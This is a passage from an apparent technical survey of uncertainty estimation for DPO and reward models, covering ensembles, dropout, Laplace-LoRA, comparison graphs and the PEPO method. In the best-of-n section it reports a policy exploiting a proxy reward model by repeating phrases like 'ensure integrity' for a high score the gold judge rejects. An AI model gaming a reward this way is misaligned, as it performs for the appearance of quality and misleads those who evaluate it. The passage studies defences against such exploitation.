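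For the summaries, one more label is equally likely to favor either one, so it carries almost no information about the reward. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that preference noise is generally of this kind and that more data is unlikely to remove it. If training includes all 100 labels, the margin settles at zero whatever weight they share. If the dataset has kept only one label, plain DPO widens the margin without limit, so the best weight is zero. Label smoothing with ε = 0.5 would also keep the margin from widening.

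For the tax pair, one label carries 0.71 bits about which case is true (1 bit minus 0.29 bits of annotator noise). A label for the first answer raises the probability of the 0.95 case from 0.5 to 0.95 and the predicted preference to about 0.91, which corresponds to a margin of 2.25. The sensible weight is 1, because a weight of 0 would discard the only evidence and a weight of 2 would count one label as two. The loss should preferably stop at a finite margin, and any money for further labels should go to this pair. A pessimist may still want a margin below 2.25, but can be cautious about the reward without ignoring the label. If 20% of labels are misclicks, the label raises the probability of the 0.95 case only to 0.77, so the tax pair should also get some discount for noise.

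Few of the methods can tell the pairs apart:

| Method | What it uses | Summaries against tax law |
|---|---|---|
| FocalPO | The policy's prediction | Same: 93% of DPO's gradient factor for both |
| PACMR-DPO | Implicit margin and sum of implicit rewards | Same margin; the sum may differ, but need not reflect the cause |
| Preference variance | One reward model's predictions | Same: both pairs add nothing to the variance |
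| XPO | No estimate for individual pairs | No distinction |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | Predictions from clear and blurred images | Detects only missing visual knowledge |
| *Active Preference Optimization* | Coverage by earlier comparisons | Different, if the features capture what is unfamiliar |

Several labels per pair would show whether annotators are evenly split. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) takes such labels from four public datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. *RA-DPO* (2026), which selects training pairs for detecting sexism, also uses annotator agreement but combines it with model confidence in one score, so a disputed example and an unfamiliar one could rank equally low.

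Detecting unfamiliar pairs is harder. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of facial expressions, the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.66 with annotators' disagreement, and the epistemic estimate, which ideally would not track disagreement at all, had a correlation of 0.59. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports that a standard rule for choosing examples by their epistemic uncertainty collapsed on emotion labels, while random choice remained stable. Weighting the summaries and the tax answers differently requires a better estimate of ignorance than a single model's prediction can provide.

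## Uncertainty from reward models: ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations

A single reward model's prediction of 0.5 doesn't show whether more data would help, but comparing several plausible reward models can. If they all predict about 0.5, as for the terse and the detailed summary, more data would change little. If half of them predict 0.95 and half 0.05, as they might for the tax answers, the existing data don't settle which answer is preferred. An ensemble consists of several models trained separately, while dropout produces variants of one model by repeatedly switching off random units. A Laplace approximation calculates how far the trained parameters could move before the model fitted the labels noticeably worse.

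### Ensembles

Each of the $M$ members of an ensemble scores a response separately. The reward estimate is the mean score, $\bar r(y)$, and the response uncertainty is the standard deviation of the scores:

$$u(y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big(r_k(y) - \bar r(y)\big)^2}$$

Ensemble members trained identically would give identical scores, so the developer has to vary their training. Houliston and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-2, each on a shuffled 90% of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. The members ranked about 67% of test pairs correctly. If the five subsets were drawn independently, any two members shared about 90% of their training pairs.

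An ensemble can also keep the data fixed and change the random seed for each member, which alters the order of the pairs and the starting values of the trainable parameters. This takes little extra memory with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze each pretrained weight matrix they modify and train two thin matrices whose product is added to it. Many members can then share one copy of the large network. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million.

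*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) gives a Bayesian reason to treat disagreement between such models as a measure of ignorance. It multiplies the loss terms for the data by random weights, randomly perturbs the prior, and treats each resulting optimum as a sample from the posterior, the distribution over parameters that remain plausible given the data. Leaving out a random tenth of the pairs is a crude version of this, with weights of 0 and 1. The perturbed prior matters because, on a subject the data do not cover, members differ only if something other than the data makes them differ. Five copies of the same pretrained network may agree about Portuguese tax law because none of them has learned anything about it.

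*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier comparisons of ensemble types. Ensembles of adapters did about as well as ensembles of full models at picking the best of several sampled responses, while ensembles that differed only in the last layer gained little. Other researchers found the members of ordinary adapter ensembles too similar and added a training term to make them differ more. The number of members also limits how precisely an ensemble can estimate uncertainty. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, a standard deviation computed from five of them is typically off by about a third.

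### Dropout

With dropout, one trained model gives a slightly different score on every pass. For UDPO, Lee and colleagues convert each pass into a preference probability $P = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ and then split the uncertainty into two parts. With $H$ for the entropy of a prediction in bits and an average taken over the passes,

$$\text{epistemic} = H(\text{average } P) - \text{average } H(P), \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \text{average } H(P)$$

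If every pass gives 0.5 for the two summaries, the average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero and the aleatoric part is 1 bit. If half of the passes give 0.95 for the tax pair and half give 0.05, the average is again 0.5, but each pass has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The remaining 0.71 bits are epistemic uncertainty, which is how much information one new label would carry about the model. UDPO's weight combines the two parts, so its loss does not distinguish between them.

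The formula uses the difference between two scores, so anything a dropout pass adds to both cancels out, but only if dropout switches off the same parts of the network for both responses. If dropout chooses those parts separately for each response, each score gets its own noise and the difference looks less certain than it is. UPO avoids this problem by running its ten passes on a classifier that reads both responses together.

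Dropout-based uncertainty has no natural scale because the developer chooses the dropout rate, and a higher rate generally spreads the scores further. Lee and colleagues also found that epistemic uncertainty was low throughout the Anthropic-Helpful data, which they attributed to the reward model having trained on the same pairs. Ensembles can have the same problem. Houliston and colleagues trained five reward models on independent 90% subsets, so about 59% of the pairs in their DPO training set were in the training data of all five, including the labels whose reliability the models were meant to help assess. Khorasani and colleagues' auxiliary policies avoid this problem because none of them scores prompts from its own training data.

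### The Laplace approximation

Instead of training or disturbing several models, a Laplace approximation examines how sharply the loss rises around one trained model. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained parameters. Near them, the loss is roughly

$$\text{loss}(\theta) \approx \text{loss}(\hat\theta) + \tfrac12\,(\theta - \hat\theta)^{\top} H\,(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

where $H$ is now the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature. The loss is a negative log-probability, so a quadratic loss corresponds to a Gaussian posterior centred on $\hat\theta$ with covariance $H^{-1}$. Where the loss rises steeply, the data pin the parameters down. Where it is flat, many values fit about equally well. As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) points out, this requires neither a change to the network nor a second one.

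The remaining step is from parameters to rewards. Let $g$ be the gradient of the reward difference $r_w - r_l$ with respect to the parameters, which measures how much the difference changes when each parameter does. Treating the difference as linear in the parameters gives it a variance of

$$g^{\top} H^{-1} g, \qquad H \approx \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,g_i g_i^{\top}$$

The sum runs over the training pairs, and $p_i$ is the predicted preference probability for pair $i$. The constant λ comes from a Gaussian prior that keeps the parameters near zero.

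Suppose the reward depends on only two features of an answer, its concision and its accuracy about Portuguese tax law, with one parameter for each and λ = 1. The dataset contains 400 pairs that differ by one unit of concision and three that differ by one unit of tax accuracy, and every prediction is 0.5. Each pair adds 0.25 to the curvature for its feature, so the total, including λ, is 101 for concision and 1.75 for tax accuracy. The standard deviation of the reward difference is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.10, for a new pair that differs by one unit of concision, and 0.76 for one that differs by one unit of tax accuracy. Three thousand more tax pairs would reduce the latter to 0.04.

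Labels affect the Laplace variance only through the model's predictions. Flipping one label moves the reward estimate but barely changes the variance, so Laplace uncertainty measures how well the data cover a comparison and does not detect misclicks.

The obstacle is the size of $H$. For a model with 70 million parameters, which is small by current standards, $H$ has $4.9 \times 10^{15}$ entries and would fill about 20 petabytes. For the single rank-8 adapter described above, $H$ has 4.3 billion entries and would fill 17 gigabytes. Large models have adapters in many layers, so implementations usually treat the layers as independent and further simplify each layer's block of $H$. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) introduced this combination of Laplace approximation and low-rank adapters, called Laplace-LoRA, in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* to remedy the overconfidence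 of models fine-tuned on small datasets.

Using only the last layer takes even less memory and computation. If this layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of 4,096 features, $H$ takes up 67 megabytes, and $g$ is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The variance then has the same form as $b^2$ in *Active Preference Optimization*, which uses it to choose pairs for labelling. However, a last-layer posterior represents only uncertainty about how to weigh the features, not about whether the network computes the right ones.

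### Preferences determine only differences

Preference labels contain no information about a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt. Two reward models can therefore make the same prediction for every pair and still give the same response scores that are ten points apart. If they belong to one ensemble, the reward of each response in a pair looks very uncertain.

The quantity that does have a meaning is the variance of the difference:

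$$\mathrm{Var}(r_w - r_l) = u_w^2 + u_l^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_w, r_l)$$

The covariance between the scores of two responses is positive if ensemble members that score one response high also score the other high. As an example, two ensembles of three members each score answers A and B.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ensemble: A | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
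| First ensemble: B | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First ensemble: A minus B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Second ensemble: A | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Second ensemble: B | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second ensemble: A minus B | −0.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

All members of the first ensemble agree that A is better by exactly 1.4, while one member of the second prefers B. Both ensembles have $u_w$ and $u_l$ equal to 1.0, so no penalty computed from these two numbers alone can distinguish them. The absolute shift, $u_w + u_l$, is 2.0 for both and cuts the initial gradient factor from 0.50 to 0.12. This is appropriate for the second ensemble but needlessly slows learning with the first. A weight of $1/(1+\bar u)$, as in TUR-DPO, halves the loss for both. The additive shift, $u_w - u_l$, is zero for both, which is appropriate for the first ensemble but applies no penalty for the disagreement in the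 second.

The standard deviation of the difference is at least the size of the additive shift, $|u_w - u_l|$, and at most the absolute shift.

The additive shift has a worse problem, because its sign can depend on the arbitrary constants. Suppose that three members score A above B by 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4. If each member's constant sets B's reward to zero, then $u_A$ is 1 and $u_B$ is 0, and a label for A gets a shift of +1. If the constants set A's reward to zero instead, then $u_A$ is 0 and $u_B$ is 1, and the shift is −1. The initial gradient factor is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, although the members predict the same preferences. In a real ensemble, the constants depend on the pretrained network, the random seed and the optimiser, and training on preference labels does not correct them.

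The same result follows from the curvature in the Laplace approximation. If a reward model has a parameter that adds the same amount to every score, its entry in every $g_i$ is zero. The data add nothing to its curvature, so its variance stays at the prior value of 1/λ. The variance of each response's score therefore includes 1/λ however much data there is, but the variance of the difference between two scores does not.

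One remedy is to subtract each member's own baseline from its rewards before measuring the spread across members. *POETS* (2026), which trains an ensemble of policies, measures uncertainty over reward differences relative to a baseline for this reason. For DPO, the baseline could be the average score of several responses from the reference policy to the same prompt. The value of $u(y)$ would then express the reward model's uncertainty about whether $y$ improves on the reference policy's responses, which is sensible to subtract in an objective that penalises leaving the reference. Methods that need only one number for the pair can more simply compute $r_w - r_l$ in each member and take the standard deviation of the results, which requires no additional passes through the models. Guo and colleagues similarly base preference variance on preference probabilities instead of rewards.

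The effect can be large. In an example from Houliston and colleagues about herbs as a cure for cancer, the chosen answer scores 0.648 with an uncertainty of 0.249, and the rejected answer scores 0.498 with an uncertainty of 0.246. If the errors are independent, as their probability-based shift assumes, the gap of 0.15 has a standard deviation of 0.35, and the preference is close to a guess. If the ensemble members' scores for the two answers have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.11, which is smaller than the gap. The reported uncertainties are consistent with both cases.

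When describing the ensemble, they state that they passed the two scores in each pair through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that sum to one. If one probability rises by 0.1, the other falls by 0.1, so both always have the same standard deviation. The average uncertainties they report for chosen and rejected texts agree to nine decimal places, at about 0.039. If the loss used these uncertainties, $u_w - u_l$ would be zero for every pair and the additive loss would be plain DPO. The printed example uses raw scores, for which the uncertainties do differ, and they do not say which version entered the loss. In their experiment, the additive scheme performed similarly to plain DPO, which one would expect whether the shift was zero or just small.

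### Robust DPO and the graph of comparisons

Uncertainty about reward differences can also come from a count of which responses annotators compared with which. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, an extended abstract at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, draw a graph for each prompt. Every response is a point, and the line between responses $i$ and $j$ has a weight $N_{ij}$, the number of times annotators compared them. The graph Laplacian $L$ is the matrix for which

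$$v^{\top} L\, v = \sum_{i<j} N_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

We can picture the comparisons as an electrical circuit in which each one is a one-ohm resistor. The resistance between two responses is low if many comparisons connect them, directly or through other responses. If annotators compared a with b ten times and b with c once, the resistance is 0.1 ohms between a and b, 1 ohm between b and c, and 1.1 ohms between a and c.

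This is closely related to the Laplace approximation, although "Laplace" has a different meaning there. If every response has its own reward parameter, every prediction is 0.5, and the prior is negligible, then $H = L/4$ and the variance of a reward difference is four times the resistance. In the example, the standard deviation of the reward difference is 0.63 between a and b and 2.10 between a and c.

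Ahmed and colleagues fix the arbitrary constant by requiring the estimated rewards for a prompt to sum to zero. They then prove that, if the graph is connected and all true rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the estimates satisfy the following bound with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$(\bar r - r)^{\top} L\,(\bar r - r) \le K, \qquad K = \frac{C}{\gamma^2}\Big(n + \log\frac1\delta\Big), \qquad \gamma = \sigma(2B)\,\sigma(-2B)$$

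Here $n$ is the number of responses and $C$ is a constant that they do not specify. The bound gives each response an uncertainty radius

$$\kappa(y) = \sqrt{K}\,\sqrt{(L^{+})_{yy}}$$

where $L^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $L$. In the example, the second square root is 0.39 for a, 0.35 for b and 0.67 for c, so the response with only one comparison gets the largest penalty. The absolute size is less useful. With $B = 1$, δ = 0.05 and $C = 1$, the radius for c is almost 16, although no reward can be further than 1 from zero. A developer would have to choose the scale by experiment and rely on the theorem only for the relative sizes.

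The worst reward within the radius is $\bar r - \kappa$, which is a familiar penalty. The optimal policy for this reward is the ordinary DPO optimum with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{-\kappa(y)/\beta}$ and then normalised. Ahmed and colleagues therefore propose reweighting a finished DPO policy instead of training it with a shifted loss.

In a small gridworld with safe and risky actions and very uneven numbers of comparisons, they made the environment twice as random as before. Robust DPO achieved an average return of 0.609, against 0.570 for DPO, with 73% fewer constraint violations. For language, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Anthropic-HH but replaced the graph with an "ambiguity score" computed from the policy's own log-probability margin, so the experiment does not test the graph-based uncertainty on language. The share of correctly ranked pairs stayed at 0.58, with an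 interval from about 0.48 to 0.67, and the average gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses rose from 21.97 to 23.05 at the strongest setting. They count the wider gap as a success, though elsewhere they describe *smaller* margins as a sign of pessimism.

Most preference datasets could not support such a test. If a prompt has a single pair, its graph has two points joined by one line, so both responses get the same radius however often annotators judged them. The factor $e^{-\kappa/\beta}$ is then the same for both, so their relative probability does not change. If a prompt has two pairs with no response in common, the graph is not connected and the theorem does not apply. The method therefore needs several overlapping comparisons for each prompt, and it provides no radius for a new response from the policy. A reward model can address both limitations because it can generalize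 from one prompt to another.

### Bayesian reward models for choosing among samples

Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model and used the result in best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ puts more pressure on errors in the reward model, much as longer training does. They tried two penalised scores, with $\Lambda$ for the Laplace variance of a response's reward and $k$ for the strength of the penalty:

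$$\bar r(y) - k\sqrt{\Lambda(y)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar r(y) - k\,\Lambda(y)$$

Their setup follows Gao and colleagues' design, in which a "gold" reward model takes the place of humans. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the proxy reward model had 70 million parameters. They drew 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. At $n$ = 12,500, the KL divergence from the original policy is about 8.4 by the standard formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

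With the unpenalised proxy, the gold score rose and then fell as $n$ grew. The Laplace penalty reduced this decline, and the penalty grew stronger at large $n$, where the selected responses are more likely to score well because of the proxy's errors. An ensemble without Laplace also did much better than the single proxy, and combining the ensemble with Laplace did better still. The two forms of penalty performed similarly, though the variance form may have been slightly better.

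One reason to penalize the variance rather than the standard deviation is that uncertainty about an arbitrary constant in the reward then leaves the ranking unchanged. All candidates in best-of-n answer the same prompt, so if the unknown constant adds the same independent contribution to each $\Lambda(y)$, subtracting $k\Lambda(y)$ lowers every score by the same additional amount. With the standard deviation, the shared contribution shrinks the differences between penalties. For example, two responses with variances of 0.01 and 0.57 have standard deviations that differ by 0.65, but adding a shared variance of 1 to both reduces the difference to 0.25.

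The combined method's uncertainty penalty ignores disagreement between the ensemble members. Its formula treats the members as independent and gives their mean a variance of $\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_k \Lambda_k$. Four members with a variance of 1 each then yield a standard deviation of 0.5, whether they all score a response at 2 or two score it at 0 and two at 4. The printed covariance also subtracts the prior term λ from the curvature when it should add it.

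These results support Laplace uncertainty as a guard against an exploitable reward model, though only at a small scale and with a synthetic judge. The paper claims in its conclusion that the benefit extends to RLHF, but its only RLHF run shows the exploitation without showing that the penalty prevents it. In that run, the proxy gave 7.1 to a response that repeated "ensure integrity" and similar phrases at length, while the gold model gave it −0.9. An important difference from DPO is that best-of-n applies the penalty to new responses, some unlike the reward model's training data, whereas a DPO penalty applies to pairs that the reward model was often trained on.

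### Posteriors inside the DPO loss

No published method seems to use a Laplace or variational posterior over a model's parameters to set the shift, weight or scale of a DPO pair. (A variational posterior's centre and spread are both learned during training.) The simplest version would need no new theory, since a developer could fit a Laplace-LoRA reward model, compute $g^{\top}H^{-1}g$ for each pair and use its square root in a pair weight. Houliston and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues' work, and their losses accept an uncertainty from any source, but they tested only the ensemble.

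The closest papers either estimate uncertainty outside DPO or model a different kind of uncertainty within it. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) learns a variational posterior over rewards from a few demonstrations, but in a reward model. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares Laplace and variational adapters for language models, drawing ten samples for each prediction, but does not use a preference loss. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) uses variational inference in DPO, but to infer which of several expert policies should handle a response. *PLC-DPO* (2026) models uncertainty about whether a label is correct, reversed or a tie. Neither of these DPO methods estimates how uncertain the reward is because of limited data.

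A more ambitious version would skip the reward model and put the posterior on the policy. Houliston and colleagues suggest training the policy with a variational objective but leave this to future work. A Laplace approximation would fit a Gaussian around the most probable policy, but with one label per pair the DPO loss has no finite minimum on which to centre it. The loss also has no separate term for a prior, although *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) interprets DPO as finding the most probable policy under a prior that favours the reference.

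The curvature would be a problem even if training stopped early. Each pair contributes to it in proportion to $\sigma(\rho)\,\sigma(-\rho)$, which is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.045 at 3 and 0.0025 at 6. As training widens the margins, the loss becomes flatter and the estimated variance of the implicit margin tends to grow, even though the dataset has not changed. A developer would have to add an explicit prior or choose a fixed point in training to measure the curvature, and either choice would affect the size of the penalty. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a last-layer Laplace approximation to policies outside language and says that the approximation should use an objective that matches how the policy makes decisions. For a penalised DPO policy, that objective would include the penalty, so the uncertainty and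 the loss would each depend on the other.

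## Uncertainty from the policy's own implicit reward

DPO removes the need for a separate reward model, but estimating uncertainty with an ensemble of five reward models gives up that advantage. A developer could keep it by measuring uncertainty in the implicit reward, which the policy already provides. In an appendix, Houliston and colleagues suggest, but do not test, three approaches: estimating the uncertainty of implicit rewards or margins directly, using the entropy of the policy's answers, or training a Bayesian policy. Barla and colleagues later built a method that uses several DPO policies and tested it on models with up to 34 billion parameters, though it adjusts for uncertainty mostly when the model generates text rather than in the loss for each pair.

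### Predictive entropy

Predictive entropy measures how much a policy's answers to one prompt vary:

$$H(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] \approx -\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi(y^n \mid x)$$

The exact value would require a sum over every possible answer, so the approximation samples $N$ answers and averages their negative log-probabilities. The only cost is the sampling. Houliston and colleagues subtract a baseline $B$, the average entropy over the preference data, and use $\sigma(H(x) - B)$ as a shift. (Their printed formulas omit the minus sign in front of the sum, which would give the largest penalty to the prompts on which the policy is most predictable.)

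The entropy is a property of the prompt, so it is the same for the chosen and rejected responses. It would therefore cancel in the additive shift $u_w - u_l$, which Houliston and colleagues mention as one possible use. It has an effect only when used as a shift by itself or in the multiplicative scheme, where equal uncertainties rescale the margin.

The sigmoid also makes the penalty nearly binary. If a typical answer has 200 tokens and each adds about one unit of entropy, the baseline is around 200. A prompt with an entropy of 205 then gets a shift of 0.993, and one with an entropy of 195 gets 0.007. Dividing the entropy by answer length would make the penalty more gradual.

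A more basic problem is that entropy measures how varied the answers are, not how uncertain their quality is. A request for a poem about the sea has high entropy because thousands of poems would do, yet annotators may easily agree on which of two is better. A policy that has memorised an outdated Portuguese tax rate may give the same wrong answer every time, with entropy near zero. Houliston and colleagues argue that high entropy in a well-trained reference policy implies varied preferences among its answers. That seems plausible for the terse and the detailed summary, but it doesn't apply to the tax answer, where entropy is low.

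Preference training can also change how well a model's probabilities track its mistakes. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that DPO makes a model overconfident because its loss rewards a wide gap between two responses rather than accurate probabilities. They trained Qwen3-4B on seven benchmarks with different methods but the same data. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the probability of the label the model chose. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

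After DPO, the average chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.806 to 0.785, while ordinary supervised training raised it to 0.879. The average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed under DPO, from 0.163 to 0.117, which the paper attributes to the model's higher accuracy. Nearly all of the fall in the first measure comes from the GSM8K mathematics problems, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The model solved 94% of those problems, so this score depends on a small number of wrong answers. The measure clearly rose on two of the other benchmarks. These results are therefore weak evidence that DPO damages confidence in general.

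It is also evidence about a different quantity, because a model can be unsure whether its own answer is correct and still estimate well which of two given answers people prefer. The result is relevant to entropy only because both come from the same output probabilities. A developer could keep the entropy from changing during training by computing it once from the reference policy.

### The spread of implicit margins

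Directly estimating the uncertainty of the implicit margin is better suited to a pair penalty. A developer trains several DPO policies, computes each policy's margin for a pair, and takes the standard deviation. The developer then trains the final policy with a weight or shift based on this standard deviation. Low-rank adapters would reduce memory use, as they do for reward models. Saving several checkpoints from a single run would take even fewer resources, but Fisch and colleagues saw no gain when they tried this with reward models.

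Implicit rewards do not have the arbitrary additive constant that reward models have, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one. Separate uncertainties for the two responses in a pair can still mislead. For example, suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, β is 1, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. No pair in the data contains C.

| | A | B | C | Implicit reward of A | Implicit margin of A over B |
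|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Policy 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.51 | 0.69 |

The ratio of A's probability to B's is the same under both policies. Their implicit rewards for A differ by 1.10 only because the second policy has moved most of its probability to C. A pair penalty should therefore use the spread of the margin, which is zero here.

A Bayesian policy would provide the same kind of estimate from one training run. Houliston and colleagues point to a variational optimiser that works much like Adam, the standard optimiser for language models. A developer could draw several sets of parameters from the resulting posterior and compare the margins they produce. The prior would also give the variational objective a finite optimum, which the DPO loss lacks.

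#### Pairs that the policies have already fitted

The spread can be small just because all the policies trained on the same label. If an annotator misclicked on a pair for which the rest of the data imply a margin of −2, three policies that have fitted the wrong label might give margins of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Their spread of 0.1 would make the wrong label look reliable.

The natural remedy is to score each pair with policies that never trained on it. Three such policies might give margins of −2.4, −2.0 and −1.6, which have a larger spread and also contradict the label. UNM-DPO already does this with its auxiliary policies, but each pair has only one auxiliary policy that did not train on it, which gives a single margin and therefore no spread.

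If four policies each train on a disjoint quarter of the data, three of them will not have seen any given pair. But each policy has trained on only a quarter of the data, so the spread in their implicit rewards will tend to overstate the uncertainty of a policy trained on all of it. A developer would have to correct for this when setting the strength of the penalty.

#### Subjects that none of them has learned

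Scoring with held-out policies does not help when the data hardly cover a subject. Policies that have learned nothing about Portuguese tax law may still give similar margins on it, just as reward models may give similar scores. The problem is worse for DPO policies because they all start as copies of the reference, with every margin at zero, whereas reward models with different random output layers differ at least somewhat from the start. A developer could add random perturbations to the starting adapters, but each policy would then start away from the reference.

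#### How far implicit rewards generalise

Held-out scoring also depends on implicit rewards being informative about new pairs, and there is reason to expect them to be less informative than explicit rewards. A reward model usually computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, so two answers that mean the same thing can easily get similar scores. An implicit reward is a sum of changes in the log-probabilities of particular tokens, so training that makes "the rate is 23%" more likely need not do the same for "you pay just under a quarter". If policies give the second answer different implicit rewards, the difference may reflect its wording rather than its quality.

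The validation losses from Barla and colleagues' DPO runs are consistent with poor generalisation. The checkpoints with the best win rates had higher losses on held-out pairs than earlier checkpoints, so stopping at the lowest loss would have selected a worse model. Overconfident margins could produce this pattern. If a policy ranks 70% of pairs correctly and all its margins are 1 or −1, its average loss is 0.61. If the margins grow to 4 and −4 with the same rankings, the loss doubles to 1.22. Held-out margins can therefore be useful for ranking but have the wrong scale for a penalty. These runs include no explicit reward model for comparison, so they do not establish that implicit rewards generalise less well than explicit ones.

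### PEPO: one policy for each part of the data

Barla and colleagues introduced Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO) in February 2026 and revised it in May. It divides the preference pairs into $L$ disjoint subsets of equal size and trains one DPO policy on each, as a separate adapter on a shared model. At generation time, it favours responses that have a reasonable probability under all $L$ policies. The ensemble itself generates the answers, so no policy has to learn the ensemble's uncertainty.

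#### The shifted loss

Each policy trains with a modified DPO loss. In the revised version, the loss adds a positive shift λ to the implicit margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\rho + \lambda), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^{-1}\Big(\frac{n}{N}\Big) - \sigma^{-1}\Big(\frac{n}{N+2}\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of labels for a pair in the policy's own subset, $n$ is the number that favour the first response, and $\sigma^{-1}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 8 of 10 labels favour the first response, the shift is 0.69 and the margin should settle at 0.69 instead of 1.39. If 80 of 100 do, the shift is only 0.10. The penalty shrinks as the number of labels grows, as a penalty for epistemic uncertainty should.

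The formula fails for ordinary preference data, where each pair has a single label, because $n/N$ is then 1 and the shift is infinite. A single policy also cannot satisfy the formula in both directions. Applied to B, which won 2 of the 10 comparisons, the formula gives a margin of −1.61 for B over A, or 1.61 for A over B. The policy cannot have margins of both 0.69 and 1.61 for the same pair. As printed, the proof fixes an order for each pair and gives a conservative margin only in that direction.

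The February version addressed this conflict by allowing ties, so that both win probabilities could be low. But the training labels contain no ties, so a policy with a constant tie parameter of 0.1 has to *widen* its margin slightly, from 1.39 to 1.46, to fit an 80–20 split.

For the language models, Barla and colleagues replaced the per-pair formula with a constant of 0.1 for all pairs. In the revised loss, this constant lowers the settled margin from 1.39 to 1.33, and either version is almost plain DPO.

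#### The minimum over policies

The final policy is proportional to the smallest probability that any of the $L$ policies gives to a response, after a correction:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \propto \min_{\ell}\; \pi_\ell(y \mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}$$

The term $\zeta_\ell(x)$ is the log ratio between policy $\ell$ and the reference, averaged over the responses to the same prompt that policy $\ell$ did not train on. It gives each policy a baseline, like the ones that make reward models comparable.

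For the two policies in the table above, the minimum probabilities without the correction are 0.20 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.10 for C, which become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 when divided by their sum. Averaging the two policies would give C a probability of 0.40, so the minimum reduces the influence of the one policy that moved towards C. If the baseline is computed from equal numbers of A and B responses, the corrected probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The policies agree on the probability of A relative to B, so the correction applies the whole penalty to C.

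This correction cannot be computed for a new prompt because the dataset contains no responses to it. It applies only in the theoretical setting, where prompts recur.

#### Generating an answer

Computing $\pi_{\text{out}}$ directly is infeasible because the normalising sum runs over all possible responses. Rejection sampling avoids the sum. In a simple form without the correction, one policy generates a response, and the sampler accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability that any of the $L$ policies gives the response, divided by the probability from the policy that generated it. If Policy 2 generates C, the sampler accepts it with probability 0.10/0.70, or one in seven. It always accepts A or B from Policy 2, because Policy 1 gives them higher probabilities.

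Across all answers in this example, the acceptance rate is 40%. It can be far lower for long texts. Barla and colleagues found that it fell towards zero as training continued, and the sampler used up its limit of about 16 attempts per answer. Generating and judging answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0 took around 80 hours on one A100 processor. They suggest that a model could output "I do not know" when the sampler runs out of attempts.

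A cheaper approximation takes the minimum for one token at a time:

$$\pi_{\text{token}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h}) \propto \min_{\ell}\;\pi_\ell(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})$$

The sum now covers only the vocabulary, and the same evaluation took 1.25 hours. This rule cannot account for disagreement later in the answer. Suppose both policies give each of two opening words a probability of 0.4. They agree completely on what follows the first word, but their probabilities overlap by only half after the second. The minimum over whole responses makes the first opening twice as likely as the second, but the token rule gives both the same probability. Barla and colleagues present the token rule as the exact optimum for a more cautious reward. That optimum would also depend on disagreement over later tokens, so their guarantee for the token rule does not follow as written.

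Both procedures produce several adapters and a sampling rule instead of a single trained model. This makes PEPO suitable for the last stage of training, as Barla and colleagues acknowledge, but hard to use before another stage.

### Coverage and the guarantee

The theory behind PEPO asks how much data a method needs to compete with a given policy. The answer depends on concentrability, which measures how well the responses in the data cover the responses that a policy would give. Let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. For a comparison policy $\pi^*$, the single-policy coefficient is

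$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

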